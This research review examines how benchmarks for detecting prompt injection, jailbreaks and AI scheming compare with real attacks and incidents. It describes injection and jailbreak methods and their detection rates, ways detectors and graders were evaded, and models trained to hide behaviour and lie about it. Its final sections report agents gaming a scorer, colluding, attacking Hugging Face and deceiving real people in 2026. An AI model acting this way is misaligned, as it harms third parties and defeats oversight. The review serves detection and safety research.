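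Finally, attackers change as agents become more capable. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the pages they had found in Common Crawl, and 66% of the pages with a copy from a year before already contained an injection then. Many of the messages therefore date from 2024 or earlier, when fewer agents could spend money or run commands.

More recent cases include clearer attempts to make money. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported a website that offered a fake Python library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the fee was only a few dollars, perhaps to stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts. The attacker's account had received some payments, but none for the requested amount. In August, *Cybercriminals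 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents.

Developers can reduce some of these problems by building tests from attacks that reach real products, as *BrowseSafe++* (2026) does for AI web browsers. It consists mainly of injections observed in use and pairs attacked pages with matching harmless ones, so that a detector cannot succeed by recognising other differences between the pages. However, it can include only attacks that somebody noticed.

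### Real people with an assigned goal

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest falls between an invented benchmark and a collection of real attacks, because the organisers chose the goal and the participants worked out how to achieve it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports that 839 people made about 462,000 attempts, using 208,095 different prompts, in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

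Each participant wrote an email to a simulated user whose AI assistant could read and send mail. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, get past the defences and make the assistant send the word "confirmation" to a specified address. At the hardest of the four levels, the assistant had to send a profit forecast contained in another email instead. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps of each attempt had worked. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the best teams won money.

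Even so, fewer than 1% of the 370,724 attempts in the first phase succeeded. Of the attempts that a detector flagged, 19% made the assistant use its email tool, compared with 4% of unflagged attempts. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between avoiding detection and making the attack work. Biswas found no such trade-off for the two larger detectors tested on BIPIA, perhaps because nobody had rewritten BIPIA's instructions to avoid detection. Some of the difference between flagged and unflagged attempts in the contest may also come from failed experiments that were too mild to trigger a detector or influence the assistant.

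After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on every attack that had made the assistant use the tool. The table gives the detection rates for four of them.

| Detector | First-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

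TaskTracker compares a language model's internal activity before and after it reads an email, to detect whether the email has changed the model's task. The text classifiers may have done worse because many attacks resembled ordinary office mail. In one successful attempt, a supposed colleague asked for help with a forgotten confirmation and promised pizza and beer. The judge and the text classifiers raised no false alarms on the organisers' harmless emails, but those emails were synthetic. Real email contains many genuine requests, so we can't tell from this result how often the detectors would interrupt normal work.

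Persistence also helped. Teams that beat the text classifier needed an average of 89 attempts before their first success, while those that beat the judge needed 506. A benchmark that tries each instruction once would not measure this difference.

The contest's attacks also exposed weaknesses that existing benchmarks had not. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, obeyed fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier tests, including AgentDojo, but 32% of those from LLMail-Inject. GPT-4o obeyed 58% in the same test, far above the success rate in the contest, which suggests that Abdelnabi and colleagues selected attacks that had already worked. The 32% figure therefore does not apply to a typical attempt.

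They then had a language model rewrite successful attacks for new goals. GPT-4o obeyed 28% of the versions that asked it to upload a file and 45% of those that asked it to delete calendar entries. Researchers can therefore collect realistic methods from people and combine them with new goals. But the contest doesn't show which goals real attackers would choose, because the organisers set the goals and paid participants to pursue them.

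### The case for testing rare but severe goals

A benchmark that copied the observed frequencies would be nearly useless for measuring protection against data theft. A detector that missed all 13 data-theft attempts found by Khodayari and colleagues but caught everything else would still detect 99.9% of the injections. A random sample of 1,000 injections would contain, on average, fewer than one such attempt, and researchers would need about 35,000 injections to expect 30.

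The expected harm from an attack also depends on its chance of success and the damage it would do. A prank that changes an assistant's tone does little harm even if it always works, while one stolen password can expose a whole company. The damage depends partly on what the targeted assistant can do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Forcepoint's researchers consider a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise pages, but a high-impact target if it can send email, run commands or make payments.

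Rare attacks can also become common quickly, because copying an instruction takes almost no effort. SC Media reports that Zscaler tested its cryptocurrency attack on 26 language models in a controlled environment, and four made the payment. Developers who waited until such attacks were common to test for them would leave those four models exposed.

Severe goals are worth including, but a benchmark should also test milder ones. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model mainly detected instructions that sounded harmful, so it could do well on a benchmark of only severe goals and still miss an innocuous-sounding request to favour one supplier. Developers need a separate detection rate for each goal, which they can then weight by the damage their own agent could do. Severe goals should also benefit the attacker, unlike InjecAgent's instruction to sell the user's Bitcoin.

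## Malicious chatbot users: synthetic conversations and human testers

In a jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, which comes from an outsider, the attacker is the user, who wants answers that the developer has trained the chatbot to refuse. A careful attacker spreads the request over several messages that each look harmless alone, so a detector has to judge the whole conversation. Paying people to write such conversations is slow and expensive, and some researchers use language models instead.

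### Evolving a deceptive conversation

Kumar and Cummings (2026), in *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures*, chose one forbidden aim, building a bomb. They wanted sets of five questions that would look like ordinary curiosity one by one but reveal the aim together. They wrote instructions for a small language model, Mistral-7B, and used an evolutionary search to improve them:

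1. They started with eight instructions, each of which asked for questions relevant to the task and told the model to hide its purpose.
2. A language model reworded the instructions to produce variants.
3. Mistral-7B wrote question sets from each variant, and a program scored the sets for deception and relevance.
4. The program kept a variant that no other beat on both scores and started again from it, for ten rounds in all.

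Both scores rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The deception score is

D = S(Q, T) / average of S(qᵢ, T)

where T is the forbidden task, Q is the five questions joined together, qᵢ is a single question and S is the similarity between two embeddings. If the whole set has a similarity of 0.6 to the task and the single questions average 0.4, D is 1.5. The relevance score is the share of sets whose similarity to the task exceeds 0.5. It stops the search from raising D with questions too vague to be of any use.

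Kumar and Cummings generated 60 sets, using the best instructions from the start, after five rounds and after ten rounds. They then set aside 13 sets that contained prohibited words such as "bomb". This removed 11 of the 22 sets made with the five-round instructions, but only two of the other 38.

### What the human raters judged

Fifty-two members of the public rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that the questions' author was trying to obtain dangerous information by deception. They saw 100 questions one at a time and then all the sets. Seeing the questions together raised the average rating by 0.64 points for the starting instructions, 0.71 after five rounds and 0.43 after ten. The search therefore widened this difference at first, then reduced it to below its starting value, which Kumar and Cummings call over-optimisation. A program can keep raising a score like D without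 making the conversations seem any more deceptive to a person.

The ratings also depended heavily on vocabulary. The sets without prohibited words averaged 4.23, barely above the midpoint of the scale, while those with them averaged 5.22. GPT-4o's ratings of the same questions clustered near the middle and varied much less than people's, so it was a poor substitute for the human raters.

Kumar and Cummings treat the study as evidence that their data capture how people deceive, but the raters judged only whether the writer of the questions seemed to have a dangerous aim. They did not assess whether the writer was a person or whether a real offender would ask such questions, and no real offender's conversation was available for comparison. The study shows that laypeople can become more suspicious when they see the questions together, which is useful in test data but a weaker property than realism.

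### A detector built on the same embeddings

To find these conversations, Kumar and Cummings trained a small neural network on seven features of each question set. Four summarise how similar the questions are to one another. The other three describe how the questions lie in the space of embeddings. One of them is angular coverage:

coverage = 1 − max cos(eᵢ − t, eⱼ − t)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two different questions, and t is the embedding of the forbidden topic. Coverage is high if all the questions approach the topic from different directions. The distance ratio is the distance from the topic to the nearest question divided by the distance to the farthest. Linearity measures how nearly the questions lie on a straight line.

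Kumar and Cummings wrote ten harmless sets themselves and took another 139 from general conversations. In testing, the detector found 16 of 18 deceptive sets and wrongly flagged 4 of 45 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.84. With only 18 deceptive sets, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. When the detector saw only the first three questions, it found the same share of deceptive sets but wrongly flagged about 9 of the 45 harmless ones.

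The choice of data may have made detection easier than it looks. Every deceptive set concerned bombs, and most of the harmless ones came from conversations about other things, so the detector could have separated the two by topic. A harder test would include harmless questions about explosives, such as a chemistry student's. The search also selected questions for their relation to the task in an embedding space, and the detector then measured that relation using the same embedding model. The "geometric footprint" that Kumar and Cummings attribute to deceptive intent may therefore be partly an artefact of their search.

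### A benchmark of 14,038 conversations

Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a much broader test set for *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), with 8,182 harmless conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks. The table groups the jailbreaks by pattern, using the paper's descriptions and counts for each source.

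| Attack pattern | From published datasets | Generated for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation from a harmless topic | 635 | 1,695 |
| Adopting a persona or role | 1,003 | 0 |
| Short appeals to trust or authority | 802 | 0 |
| One malicious message late in a harmless conversation | 0 | 729 |
| Final request to turn earlier material into something harmful | 0 | 469 |
| Instructions to override the model's rules | 0 | 318 |
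| Coded wording | 111 | 0 |
| Harmful aim split into small steps | 94 | 0 |

Few of Hu and colleagues' 5,856 jailbreaks are likely to come from real offenders. The researchers generated 55% of them because the published datasets concentrate on a few tactics. Many of the published attacks come from benchmarks that other researchers designed, and the largest source consists of red-team attacks, although Hu and colleagues describe the published attacks as ones that people attempted against deployed systems.

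Their detector first summarises each message separately, then uses a second network to look for patterns across the summaries, returning to individual words when necessary. It found 92.1% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not trained for the task, found 78.3%, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Llama 3.3 70B, reading only the last four turns, found 36.2%.

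Hu and colleagues report these results only for the whole benchmark, not for each pattern. Their detector missed about 460 jailbreaks, almost as many as there are in the group where a final request makes earlier material harmful. The misses could be spread evenly across the patterns, or the detector could be missing nearly every jailbreak that follows one of them.

The comparison with Claude also favours the new detector because its 98,626 training conversations include the same generated patterns. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared certain messages with the training data, but a reworded conversation from the same generator would pass this filter. A leave-one-dataset-out test, like Fomin's for prompt injection, would show how much the detector relies on familiar sources.

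The way the synthetic conversations were generated may have influenced what the detector learned. In jailbreaks, it gave more weight to later user messages, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had learned to recognise escalation. But two of the generated patterns always put the malicious message late in the conversation. A detector could learn to rely on that position and miss an attacker who makes the malicious request early and then changes the subject.

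Despite the detector's low false-positive rate, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct in deployment if one conversation in 1,000 were malicious.

### When the harmless users are invented

That calculation assumes that real users would set off alarms as rarely as those in the benchmark. The assumption can fail badly, as Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found with a detector called GradSafe. It pairs a user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which indicates how the language model's parameters would change if it were trained to give that reply. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the score is

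score = cos(g, g_unsafe)

where g is the gradient for the new text and g_unsafe is the average for known unsafe requests. Sheta and colleagues applied this to every run of three consecutive user messages and took the highest score as the score for the conversation.

The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. For the harmless conversations, Sheta and colleagues first used 183 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. They then replaced these with 2,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection and kept the attacks the same. The 98% in the table is calculated from the published F1 score.

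| Harmless conversations | AUROC | False-positive rate at the threshold set on synthetic data | Attacks found when about 10% of harmless conversations are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% | 98% |
| 2,000 from WildChat | 0.76 | 90.9% | 40% |

An operator who set the threshold using the synthetic conversations would still catch about 98% of these attacks but would block nine in ten real users. Raising the threshold to block only one in ten of them would cut detection to 40%.

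Some of the change comes from length. The synthetic conversations mostly had two turns, while Sheta and colleagues chose WildChat conversations that matched the attacks in length, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. But a version of the detector that scored each conversation only once did just as badly, with false positives rising from 15% to 91%, so content must matter too. Real users write about emotional or sensitive subjects, give technical instructions and play roles, and Gemini's polite exchanges included none of this.

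Sheta and colleagues also found jailbreak templates among the WildChat conversations and left them in, labelled as harmless, so some of the false alarms may be correct detections. These templates are the only attacks in the study that people tried in ordinary use, but detecting them counts as an error.

### Detection by attack pattern

Unlike Hu and colleagues, Sheta and colleagues report separate results for each type of attack. The table gives the AUROC against the WildChat conversations for versions of the detector that score one message at a time or three together. It omits a group of three attacks.

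| Attack pattern | Attacks | One message | Three messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 32 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Framing of the request | 68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Demands about the output's format | 23 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Hidden intention | 109 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Obfuscation | 156 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Direct request | 146 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Automated gradual escalation | 149 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

People wrote the attacks in the first six rows, and a language model carried out those in the last row. The model used a published method called Crescendo to pursue 200 forbidden aims, and 149 of its conversations succeeded. When the detector read single messages, it did no better than chance on these. When it read three messages, it ranked the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations.

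The synthetic attackers here were much harder to catch than the real ones, although synthetic attackers are often easier. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the synthetic attackers' formal, neutral messages looked more innocent than the messy ones real people write. The harmful material usually appeared in the chatbot's replies, which this detector doesn't read. A researcher would have rejected the detector after testing it only on the automated attacks, but would have thought it nearly perfect after testing it only on the human attacks and synthetic harmless conversations.

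More context also made the detector worse, probably because harmless messages diluted the signal from the dangerous one. On a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector instead worked best when given the whole conversation, but its AUROC was still only 0.59.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has protected a chatbot in public use with detectors trained on invented conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted kinds include school chemistry and common medicines, and the forbidden kinds include obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase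 them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers then train one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the chatbot's answer as it is written, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to test a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. The testers received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets detailed answers to all of them. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

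The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot useless. To reduce refusals, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds using WildChat and another dataset, so they did not rely on invented harmless users alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the improved version refused about 19 more than the unguarded model did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, so the average understates the increase for people whose harmless work most resembles an attack. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

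This version had not gone through the 4,720 hours of testing. Its main result, a fall in successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, came from synthetic attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, describes a later public demonstration in which participants tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had ended after five days, the system would have seemed secure.

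### The 2026 successor

The first system checked questions and answers separately, and testers found ways to exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. They then reduced the compute needed by using a lightweight first stage that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final system, this stage is a probe that reads Claude's internal activations, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

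Testers attacked four versions. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, which Cunningham and colleagues define as those that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Cost relative to first design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
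| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, at one in 198,000 attempts, but a single jailbreak is weak evidence that this system was more secure than the first design. At the first design's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average in that many attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

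The saving in cost is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running one of the company's larger models. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was an estimate of the increase in refusals in a small sample from 2025, and the 0.05% is the share of all traffic refused during a month of operation. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the first design, which makes the fall about a third.

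### How closely paid testers resemble offenders

Paid testers can invent methods that no generator was programmed to produce. But they pursue a goal that somebody else chose, as did the students who played dishonest employees for points, and the results depend on that choice.

Sharma and colleagues count only universal jailbreaks as a full success because they assume the attacker is a non-expert who needs reliable, detailed help with almost every step of making a weapon. An expert who lacked one piece of information would need only one answer, so a system can pass the test for universal jailbreaks and still help such an expert. More than 30 of the testers' reports contained an answer to the easiest of the ten questions, and four contained an answer to the hardest.

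Testers also wanted a high score, whereas a real offender would want a weapon. A program graded each answer against a list of expected details, and Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others obtained very long answers that earned points because of their length. Neither tactic would help an offender much. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. In a test by Cunningham and colleagues, one kind of disguise lowered Claude's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. A tester could be paid for an answer with half the expected details, but an offender who followed it might fail.

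Anthropic argues that its public demonstration was easier to beat than a real service. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real offender would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate repeatedly flagged users and fix weaknesses as it found them.

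Other differences could make offenders more dangerous than testers. Sharma and colleagues chose their testers partly for their ethical judgment, and acknowledge that people with stronger incentives might find more powerful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result therefore depended on who the testers were and how much time they spent, and the same may be true of the failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system.

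Anthropic bases its comparison with real threats on reasoning about the test conditions and cites no records of people caught seeking such information from a chatbot. The comparison therefore cannot show whether offenders ask for whole procedures or single facts, or how many times they try before giving up. A developer could check this against accounts it has suspended for misuse, although those would again include only the people it had noticed.

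Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* may provide some evidence about attackers who chose their own goals. It pays for universal jailbreaks in deployed systems, partly to encourage reports of jailbreaks that are already public. The people who wrote the public jailbreaks chose their own goals, but many may have been hobbyists who only wanted to show that it could be done.

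## AI agents with unauthorised aims: invented motives and the incidents of 2026

The attackers described so far were people, or language models standing in for people, as with the dishonest employees. Developers also want to detect AI agents that act against their wishes without being told to. They worry most about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aim while appearing to cooperate. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) notes that current models rarely scheme unprompted, so researchers have to induce it. Real cases would also be hard to collect, because a model that hid its aim well would leave an ordinary-looking record.

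Researchers simulate AI agents with unauthorised aims mainly by instructing a model to play a malicious role or by training it until it behaves as if it had a hidden aim.

### Assistants told to mislead

In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed AI assistants to be either benign or malicious when advising simulated users. The advice covered eight kinds of decision, including financial choices, social relationships and ethical conduct. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o generated the conversations, and each simulated user had a short personality description from a public dataset.

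The malicious assistants had instructions to lead users towards worse decisions, but no step-by-step method. They used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. When one user was considering reporting unethical behaviour at work, the assistant praised the integrity of the user's father, warned that a report could lead to a dead-end job or dismissal, and then suggested a milder course that would protect the user's career and ability to feed their dog.

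Malicious assistants that had no chance to plan tended to openly contradict the user's stated goal, and users often noticed and refused. Those that planned first agreed with the user, stressed the risks and then introduced an alternative, and they received lower manipulation scores. Users accepted the advice in 36% of scenarios when the conversation lasted an extra turn, compared with 15% when it did not.

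The detector was a language model prompted to consider intent. When it had to answer yes or no, it missed 73% of the malicious assistants on average and raised almost no false alarms. When it rated manipulation from 0 to 10 instead, with a threshold of 2, it missed 20%. The ratings evidently reflected signs of manipulation that the yes-or-no answers did not. But Pi and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on these conversations, so it may work less well on new ones. Detection was most accurate for financial decisions, perhaps because misleading investment claims and pressure are easier to spot than a subtle remark about a friendship.

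These assistants gain nothing from a user's bad decision. An assistant with its own aim might pursue something narrower, such as keeping the user reliant on it, and give good advice on everything else.

### Models trained to hide something

An instructed model is still doing what it was told, so Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to hide something. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They started with a written description of each hidden behaviour and had Claude write about 2,000 questions, some meant to trigger it and some not. A Qwen model that could see the description answered the questions, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections. They then trained the Qwen model on these answers with the description removed, so that it would behave the same way without being told.

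This produced 13 models. Some avoid requests that could increase animal suffering, present themselves as better than rival models, or invent citations when asked about AI safety. Others act on a secret belief about the user's gender, or do badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. All usually deny their behaviour when asked about it. Only some of these behaviours amount to a goal. Protecting animals could be a goal, but inventing citations is a habit unless it serves some purpose.

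A false denial is also not necessarily a lie. A model trained to claim the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to repeat the sentence without believing it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier trained models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They checked their own models by reading the reasoning each one writes before answering. For example, one model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine endings in a French translation. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so.

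They then compared four lie detectors by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, and guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors used the model's internal activations or the probabilities of its answers. These three had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that the original Qwen models told when prompted, but scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained lies. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82.

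That last score is partly due to how the test was designed. To show that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers need some way of detecting the lie. Here they used the model's written reasoning, which gave an advantage to the detector that reads it. The test would have excluded a model that kept its aim out of its reasoning as well as its answers, because researchers could not have confirmed that it was lying.

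### Which lies escape which detectors

Lies also differ in why they are told. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains some lies that models were prompted to tell and others that they were trained to tell. According to Cooney and colleagues, two common types of detector did little better than guessing in many of its settings.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) examined how well a detector trained on some kinds of lie detects other kinds. They asked models a question neutrally, then again under some form of pressure, and looked for contradictions. This gave them about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings.

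| Kind of lie | Example of the pressure | Detectors trained on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an ability | A chess program faces deletion if it plays too well | Almost always failed |
| Agreeing with the user | The user states a wrong opinion | Worked fairly well if trained on similar flattery |
| False facts | The model manages the image of a family with a criminal conviction to hide | Failed if trained on hidden abilities |
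| False explanations | A star marks one answer, and the model picks it but gives another reason | Failed if trained on hidden abilities |
| Role-play | A company spokesperson has to play down contamination | Failed if trained on false facts |

Detectors based on Gemma 3 models improved from an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking the same model without training it. Fomin found a similar drop for prompt injection detectors on datasets left out of training. One exception was a detector trained on models that denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters. It also worked on the chess program, because both lies involve claiming to be less capable than one is.

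Some of the failures may be due to wrong labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed. They admit they find even their best labels hard to trust.

### The case against the labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this difficulty affects the whole field. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve an outcome. They treat a model as having a belief or an aim to the extent that assuming so predicts its behaviour. They contend, for three reasons, that researchers lack examples they can confidently label by this standard.

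Apparent deception may be a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, reflex is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without any aim of deceiving her.

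The model may also be playing a role. In one widely used test, it is a secret service agent who has to reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with false assurances and stage directions about its own posture and voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often named an AI safety researcher. In an early version of a Liars' Bench setting, the user said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon and allowed only a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that the error was deliberate, which defeats the purpose of deceiving the user.

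Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. Gemini may therefore believe that it is Qwen when it says so, but a researcher who compared its answers across prompts would classify that answer as a lie.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, though they do not claim that the detectors will fail. A developer would want such evidence before halting a model's release because of a detector's result. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning cover only the deception that appears in that reasoning. Training a model to hold a belief does not show that the model actually holds it.

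### Detecting falsehoods instead of intentions

The strongest reply is to give up on intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model itself believes to be false. In their notation, an answer contains one if it asserts some statement s and

Bel(¬s | C)

holds, where C is everything that came before the answer, including the model's reasoning. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief. The conversation may contain clear proof, such as a test result that the model then misreports. The model may say the opposite once the pressure to lie is removed. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

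The first kind needs no theory of what the model wants, and Hollinsworth and colleagues built almost their entire training set from it and from well-known facts. The set contains 163,016 conversations, most of them existing examples with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. The researchers trained probes on models' internal activations and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no" to the same question. Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever the rest of the conversation contributes to both.

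The probes also detected lies that could not be identified from the conversation alone. Two trained models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the reasoning removed, one probe distinguished their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it found 94% of the lies, with a false-positive rate of 3%. Hollinsworth and colleagues report these results in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective, so the earlier failure may have been due to narrow training data or weak probes.

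This answers part of the objection. Smith and colleagues had considered the same approach and agreed that a falsehood detector could catch a deceiver under questioning, but they expected it to raise the same doubts about reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs. These doubts do apply to the trained models, because the label depends on the assumption that training instilled the belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues also concede that their data are largely artificial, and the method does not cover statements that are true but misleading.

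In two sabotage tests, the probes did slightly better than language models that read the agents' actions. The probes' AUROC was 0.987 against 0.977 in SHADE-Arena, and 0.980 against 0.976 in BashArena. But the agents had received their secret task as an instruction. Storf and colleagues likewise found that monitors chosen entirely on synthetic examples could detect instructed scheming in more realistic environments, although tuning the monitors more heavily on those examples did not improve them further.

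### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

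Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw, and an estimated 30% to 40% of these tasks were impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached a solution, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such check. Agents also joined the attack to help the others, and some risked failing their own task to do so. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical.

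This judgement rests on about 1,300 records that include the agents' reasoning. The investigators had six days and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the motives look more innocent than they were.

AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents used material that an earlier one had left for them. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

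AISI concludes that the agents misbehaved in order to solve their assigned task. Some tried to deceive people, though nobody had told them to. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Faulty prompts cannot explain every case, because other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Invented and observed motives

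| Case | Aim | Where the aim came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues | Lead the user to a worse decision | Instruction |
| Cooney and colleagues | Protect animals, promote itself, conceal knowledge or ability | Training |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Avoid deletion, please the user | Pressure in the prompt |
| SHADE-Arena and BashArena | Complete a secret second task | Instruction |
| Hugging Face incident | Get a passing score, help other agents | Pursuit of the assigned task |
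| AISI incident | Solve the assigned task | Pursuit of the assigned task |

Most of the invented agents have a second aim that competes with their work, whereas the agents in both incidents broke the rules mainly to do their work. Storf and colleagues chose flagrantly malicious second tasks for their tests to distinguish them from milder misconduct such as gaming a score, but the attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to game a score.

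The difference could affect detection. In BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to assess the answer to "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" An agent that attacked a company to pass its assigned test could truthfully answer no. Asking whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for would fit the incidents better, but they chose the narrower question because broader ones caused false alarms in long sessions, and many of the Hugging Face records ran to millions of words or word fragments. The invented agents also act alone, so these tests do not show whether a detector would notice hundreds of agents that each contribute a small part.

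The invented cases resemble the incidents more closely in their methods. Some of AISI's agents invented identities and made false claims to real people, which a detector of knowing falsehoods might catch whatever the motive. These actions are also better evidence of strategic deception than anything Smith and colleagues had in 2025, because the agents adapted their approach to the person they were trying to persuade. One old doubt remains, because AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

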